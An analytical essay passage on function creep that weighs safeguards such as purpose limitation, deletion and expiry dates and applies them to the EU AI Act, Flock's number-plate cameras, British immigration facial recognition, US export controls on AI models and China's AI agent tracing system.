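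The well-known cases are also a biased sample. People write about databases that spread to new uses, but hardly anyone writes about one that did a single job for thirty years and then closed. Without a count of comparable systems, no one can say how often creep occurs. A fair sample would include Britain's television licensing database, which had kept to its purpose when critics reviewed it in 2009, and proposals that failed, such as the data-sharing clauses. It would also include the software in scanners and copiers that prevents people from copying banknotes. That software runs on the owner's equipment and works against the owner's wishes, much as client-side scanning would, but it has not become a general check on what people copy. The objection defeats the claim that creep is inevitable, but it is much weaker against a warning based on a particular system's design, the demand for new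 uses and the powers of the government concerned.

Others object that the warning could block any useful system. It could if low cost were the only premise, since almost any database can serve another purpose. But the other premises exclude most systems. For example, few people want to misuse a library catalogue, and a court could easily stop them. Even when the warning applies, adding a safeguard may be better than refusing to build. In the earlier example, suppose the system raises the chance of the harmful use by 50 percentage points, so the expected harm is 25 and the benefit is 20. If a safeguard costing 2 cuts the increase to 20 points, the expected harm falls to 10, and the city should build the system with the safeguard.

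### Which safeguards work

Purpose limitation, the ban on incompatible new uses of personal data, weakens the premise that existing checks will fail. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out this rule and requires the original purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". Article 6(4) lists what an organisation must consider when it judges whether a new use is compatible: the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

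The city that reads number plates to bill drivers could probably use the records to decide which roads to resurface, since the purposes are related and no driver would suffer. It probably could not sell them to car insurers, because drivers would not expect it and might pay more for insurance.

The exemptions are broad, however. The GDPR treats archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as compatible purposes if the organisation applies suitable safeguards. An organisation can also skip the compatibility test if people consent, or if a law permits the new use as a necessary and proportionate way to serve aims such as national security, crime prevention or tax collection. Police work falls under a separate directive, and national security lies outside EU law. Purpose limitation therefore restrains a company or a council much more than a government, which can pass a law permitting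 the new use. The British certificate that gave police live data from London's congestion cameras used a similar exemption in older legislation.

Narrow technical design makes it harder to put a system to new uses. Abelson and colleagues gave the examples of speed cameras that detect only vehicles breaking the limit at one spot, and phone networks that can support only a limited number of wiretaps at once. A police force with few taps has to choose its targets, whatever the law allows. This safeguard doesn't suit client-side scanning, because child protection organisations keep finding new abuse images that must be added to the list of images to detect. Any process for adding them could also be used to add other targets.

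Deletion also makes new uses harder, since nobody can search records that no longer exist, and it makes a reversal harder to undo. Destroying the DNA samples mattered for this reason. A profile in the database is a string of numbers used mainly to identify someone, but a sample contains the person's whole genome, which could later reveal disease risks. But deletion destroys useful evidence, and it fails if copies survive elsewhere. When Rowlands was writing, European police forces already had agreements to search one another's DNA databases.

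An expiry date makes expansion easier to reverse, because supporters have to win a new vote and opponents only have to block one. The EU's temporary law on voluntary scanning dates from 2021, and legislators had already extended it once, to April 2026. In March 2026 Parliament rejected another extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). Once the law lapsed, legislators could no longer extend it and had to pass a replacement, as Tar's *Online platforms could regain EU legal basis to voluntarily detect child abuse* (2026) explains. They did so in July, with an expiry date of 3 April 2028. Parliament's amendments excluded end-to-end encrypted services, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. The expiry date gave Parliament the leverage to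 narrow the scanning. The Council and the Commission now want to make voluntary scanning permanent, which would remove that leverage.

Independent audit, like purpose limitation, strengthens the existing checks, but only if the auditors can see what the system does. For client-side scanning, Abelson and colleagues suggested that lawmakers give auditors the same legal protection as the organisations that compile the lists, so that they could examine the images. Such an audit could catch a secretly added target, but it couldn't stop a parliament from openly voting to add one.

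## Function creep in AI systems, surveillance and regulation

Judging whether a system has drifted from its purpose requires knowing what that purpose was. The purpose is obvious for a camera that reads number plates to bill drivers, but not for a general-purpose model, which people can use for many tasks without rebuilding it. The company selling such a model usually hopes that customers will find uses the company did not plan for.

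### Does an AI system have a purpose to depart from?

Kornweitz argued that algorithmic systems in general are routinely repurposed, so the term "function creep" is misleading because it implies that repurposing is an exception. A company might install a system to control who enters its site, then use it to record attendance, and then, in a pandemic, to check whether workers are wearing masks.

His main example is the United Nations World Food Programme, whose local partners enter the biometric data of people receiving food aid into a database called SCOPE. The programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics company with ties to the intelligence sector, to streamline its logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The programme said Palantir had no access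 to the personal data. The database worked as it had before, but the mere possibility of another use had put people at risk.

The example shows that a possible use can do harm before anyone adopts it, but it is less convincing as an objection to the concept of function creep. The workers were alarmed because they had accepted the database as a way of distributing food, and spying is a different purpose. Even if software has no single purpose, a particular deployment can have a stated one. For example, a hospital might install a language model to summarise doctors' letters. If managers later use the summaries to rank the doctors, staff can object that the hospital told them the model was for something else.

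Kornweitz could reply that the managers also wrote the original purpose, and he is right that the people in charge of a system usually define its proper use. He also pointed out that repurposing can expose a fault. Researchers studying software that scored patients' health risks inferred the patients' race, which the software did not use. They found that the software rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it used past spending on care to measure need. A strict ban on new uses might have prevented that research.

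*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford University report by Bommasani and colleagues, described general-purpose models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It gave an early warning that every adapted system would inherit the flaws of the model underneath. In 2021, adapting a model often meant training it further on examples of the new task. Now a written instruction is often enough, so for many tasks a new use costs almost nothing extra. The first of the five premises behind a warning of function creep, that a system can serve other uses at little cost, therefore holds for nearly every general-purpose model. Because this premise no longer helps to separate risky deployments from harmless ones, a critic has to rely on the other four.

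### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assumes that an AI system has a purpose. Article 3(12) defines the "intended purpose" as the use the provider (roughly, the developer) intends, including the context and conditions set out in the provider's documentation. A stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended purpose falls within certain areas, such as law enforcement, border control, education or access to essential services. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

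The EU AI Act comes close to a legal test for function creep by requiring a new assessment after some later changes. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Article 25 extends this to deployers, the organisations that use the system. If an agency buys a chatbot meant for office work and uses it to decide who receives a public benefit, the new purpose makes the system high-risk, and the agency takes on the provider's legal duties. The original provider must supply information to help, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses.

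The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk rules, including Article 25, were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

A test based on intended purpose also works badly for chatbots. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) asked whether ChatGPT's intended purpose is answering questions, automating work, offering comfort, or possibly all of these. Its technical function, generating text from prompts, stays the same whether someone uses it as a search tool or as a therapist. If a provider describes the purpose only as generating text, a change of role will never count as a change of purpose. Ferrario recommended that providers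 also document the social roles a system may take on and list the uses they do not intend.

This would help, though Ferrario considered it impractical to anticipate every change and warned that companies might exploit vague wording to avoid a new assessment. The Act gives them some reason to do so, since a change the provider planned for is not a substantial modification. Vague wording in the law behind Britain's DNA database had a similar effect.

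A system can also change a great deal while its purpose stays the same. In one of Ferrario's cases, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains the model on new data for about a month, and the hospital's engineers make further changes. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many of the clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

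### Flock's number-plate cameras

AI can also make records useful for purposes other than the one they were collected for. A million photographs of passing cars are of little use to a detective who has to look through them by hand, but software can turn them into an index that anyone with access can search.

Flock Safety, an American company, supplies thousands of police agencies with cameras that photograph every passing car. The software uploads each car's plate, colour, make and model, along with the time and place, to a searchable database. Agencies commonly search thousands of other agencies' networks, even with no reason to think the car has left the area, according to *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* (Hively, 2026) describes searchable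 databases that also include pedestrians and drone footage.

Many cities accepted number-plate readers because they help police solve crimes. The debate changed when the Trump administration stepped up immigration enforcement, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). In May 2025, news emerged that local officers were running national searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Stanley's *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (2025) argued that this should not have surprised anyone, because the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had reported in 2019 that ICE was using a system made by a Flock competitor. Giaritelli's *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (2026) reports that more than 2,300 police departments now assist ICE, and that their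 help can include sharing Flock data.

Flock replies that it is the only major company in its field without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. But ICE does not need a contract if a local officer will run the search. The system has safeguards meant to restrict searches that mention immigration. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that, according to Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, officers had got around them by giving "hehehe" or "LOL" as the reason for a search. Some of those searches may predate the auditing controls that Flock introduced in August 2026 (Duffy, 2026, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*).

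Cities that bought cameras to catch local car thieves had joined a national system for finding immigrants, often without a vote on joining it. This looks like function creep in Koops's sense. In October 2026, about three dozen politicians complained to ICE about "the quiet expansion of a federal surveillance system".

Even a city that holds a debate may get poor information. In April 2026 a council member in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, asked whether Flock's system made heat maps showing where a vehicle had been over time. The company's chief information security officer said it did not "create a pattern or heat map of an individual's movement". Marlow and Stanley (2026), in *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils*, accused the company of lying. If they are right, the council was discussing a less intrusive system than the one Flock was selling.

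Not every scandal involving the cameras is function creep. The surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest reports in *UK Home Office deployed live facial…* (2026) that an Illinois sheriff's office suspended its Flock system after a former deputy was indicted. It also lists a case of a deputy accused of searching for an ex-partner's plate, which would be individual abuse if true. Searches about protests are harder to classify. EFF found that police sometimes targeted known activist groups, which goes beyond individual abuse if supervisors approved.

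The cost and demand premises are well supported here, and the company's internal checks look weak. Reversal is easier than it was for the DNA database. ABC7 New York's *Flock cameras are getting mobbed nationwide* (2026) reports that Fort Collins, Eugene, Madison, Knoxville, Syracuse and Walla Walla have switched off cameras or cancelled contracts, and none of them needed a ruling from an international court. But their residents still pass other towns' cameras, and cancelling a contract cannot undo searches agencies have already made. The balance of harm and benefit supports restricting the cameras more than refusing them altogether. A town can keep much of their benefit against local crime if it stops sharing data and forbids its own officers to search on behalf of ICE.

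### Live facial recognition in British immigration enforcement

Live facial recognition measures each face that passes a camera and compares the measurements with a watchlist. If the software finds a possible match, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to approach the person. In Britain, police forces used it for several years before Immigration Enforcement, part of the Home Office, adopted it.

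Immigration Enforcement originally planned a time-limited "proof of concept" for live facial recognition at one port, looking only for people returning in breach of a deportation order (*Live Facial Recognition Policy Document*, 2025). The trial took place in November 2025 at Holyhead in Wales, where ferries arrive from Dublin. The cameras scanned more than 7,500 faces, according to The Detail's *Dublin passengers scanned with controversial tech by UK border force*. Harkness (2026) reported three arrests in *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister*.

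The plan then widened in small steps. By February 2026, Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) no longer included the phrase "proof of concept". It allowed for more than one port and added people wanted on warrants for immigration crimes. In October, a further version added administrative enforcement, which can involve people who have broken immigration rules without committing a crime, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). In November, Harkness described plans to use cameras in public places and transport hubs to look for people who had overstayed their visas. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) also listed public events among the places under consideration. By early December, the broadcaster LBC had reported that immigration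 officers had tested the cameras in Manchester.

Each step was easy to take. For the trial, Immigration Enforcement built its watchlist from images the authorities had already lawfully collected, and two police forces supplied equipment and staff. The cameras can be mounted on vans, so officers can move them easily. To look for a new group of people, they mainly need to change the list, much as a government could with client-side scanning. The legal step was also easy, because Immigration Enforcement relied on "implied powers" from the Immigration Act 1971, which Parliament passed decades before the technology was in use.

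The Home Office argues that the technology supports powers the department already has. Its rules require a specific justification for each deployment, restricted watchlists and a human decision before any enforcement action, and the system immediately deletes the data of anyone who does not match. It also published its policies, so the programme was hardly secret. But Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said that the Home Office had acted "quietly", and that looking for people suspected of administrative breaches was different in kind from looking for criminals. The day after the November reports, according to Harkness, the relevant documents had disappeared from the government's website and a new page gave almost no information, which made the change harder to follow.

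The wider use also depends on the quality of old records. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, pointed to earlier errors in the government's digital visa records and warned that watchlists drawn from the same databases could lead officers to stop people wrongly. An officer could now stop someone at a railway station because of a mistake that would previously have led to a frustrating phone call.

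The government's own plans provide unusually good evidence of demand. Ministers have promised a law on police use of facial recognition, with an independent regulator, but how far the law restrains immigration officers will depend on whether it covers administrative enforcement as well as crime. Ending the scheme should be easier than shrinking the DNA database was, because the system does not keep the faces of people who don't match. The trial led to only three arrests from more than 7,500 scans, though it was looking for a small group. A longer watchlist would probably produce more arrests and more mistaken stops.

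Some British councils that have not used facial recognition could start without buying any equipment, because their security cameras already have the function. Manufacturers sell AI-equipped cameras that can also detect weapons or "aggressive behaviour", and customers choose which functions to switch on, according to Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026). Preston and North Tyneside each run more than 100 cameras with facial recognition, which Preston says helps it deter and detect crime and anti-social behaviour.

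### Export controls on AI models

Governments' powers over AI can also acquire new uses. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July.

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology away from hostile countries, and American law allows them for reasons of national security and foreign policy. There was some precedent for applying them to AI models. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models (the numbers a model learns in training), but the next administration abandoned it that May. The security argument for such controls is reasonable, since a model that is good at breaking into computers could help a hostile state, and a company that offers it online may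 make it available abroad.

In October 2026 the legal affairs site Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. An executive order of June 2026 had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Companies may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review when a competitor has just lost its two best products.

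Everyone could see the withdrawal and argue about it, so it doesn't count as function creep. The arrangement that followed is a stronger example. If the threat of export controls now gives the government a say over which models companies may release, its power over exports has become close to a licensing power, though the order denies that any licensing exists. This is close to the unacknowledged transformation that Koops described. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it harder to hold the debate that has been missing.

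Since the legal power already existed, the government could use it in this way with little effort, and it clearly has an interest in doing so. The checks on this use are uncertain because American courts often defer to the executive on national security. The models came back within three weeks, but the government kept the same power to act again. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends partly on one's view of licensing. Someone who wants the government to license powerful models could still object to this method, because a statute could set out criteria and a right of appeal.

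Britain changed the role of its AI Safety Institute much more openly. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Because ministers had stated the new aims, critics could object to them at once. The change narrowed the institute's mission in some respects, and is hard to describe as mission creep.

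### Tracing AI agents in China

China's national system for tracing AI agents to their owners, which was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, is a chance to apply the warning about function creep to a power that has little history. AI agents carry out tasks for people, such as making bookings or payments, and if one defrauds a stranger, the victim may have no idea who is responsible. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who described the system in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, work for the company and the state bodies behind it, so they know it well but are not independent.

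The system divides the information between two government agencies. An owner first proves their identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which passes on a code instead of a name. The State Information Center then links this code to the agent. Only the ministry knows whose code it is, and only the center knows which agents belong to it. Businesses that deal with the agent learn neither. To trace an agent, a legal authority must compel the center to reveal the code and then compel the ministry to identify the person.

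This makes each trace take more work, which guards against casual use. But He and colleagues acknowledged that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone in the system, and that no technical control would block an improper request. They warned that a power first authorised for serious crime could spread to administrative offences, civil disputes or routine surveillance. In their view, no technical design can prevent this, because the law determines which traces are permitted.

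They proposed three institutional remedies: an independent oversight body with real enforcement powers, regular reviews with expiry dates for the tracing power, and published statistics on its use. The reviews and statistics would make gradual expansion easier to notice, and an expiry date would make it easier to reverse. The system they described included none of these remedies. Oversight also conflicts with the privacy design. Each agency can keep a log of its own part in a trace, but no one can combine the two logs to check the whole process. An auditor who could combine them could also connect agents with their owners.

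The system can also expand in other ways. The center can cut off all of one owner's agents, though formally only when an authorised government agency asks. He and colleagues wrote that it was not yet settled which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal, and such loose limits make the power easy to extend. Registration is voluntary under present law, but Aadhaar shows how a voluntary form of identification can become hard to refuse once enough businesses expect it.

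The warning is plausible here, but it is still a forecast. Demand for wider tracing is easy to imagine, and all the checks on tracing belong to the same state that would do it. He and colleagues declined to judge whether Chinese courts would restrain it. Tracing also has a real benefit, because fraud victims need a way to reach the person responsible, and legal tracing is the only one the system leaves them. The researchers plan to report how often the authorities use the power, if government secrecy rules allow, and said they would not treat a low number as proof of success. A breakdown by type of case would be more useful than a total, because it could show whether tracing had spread from serious crimes to minor ones.
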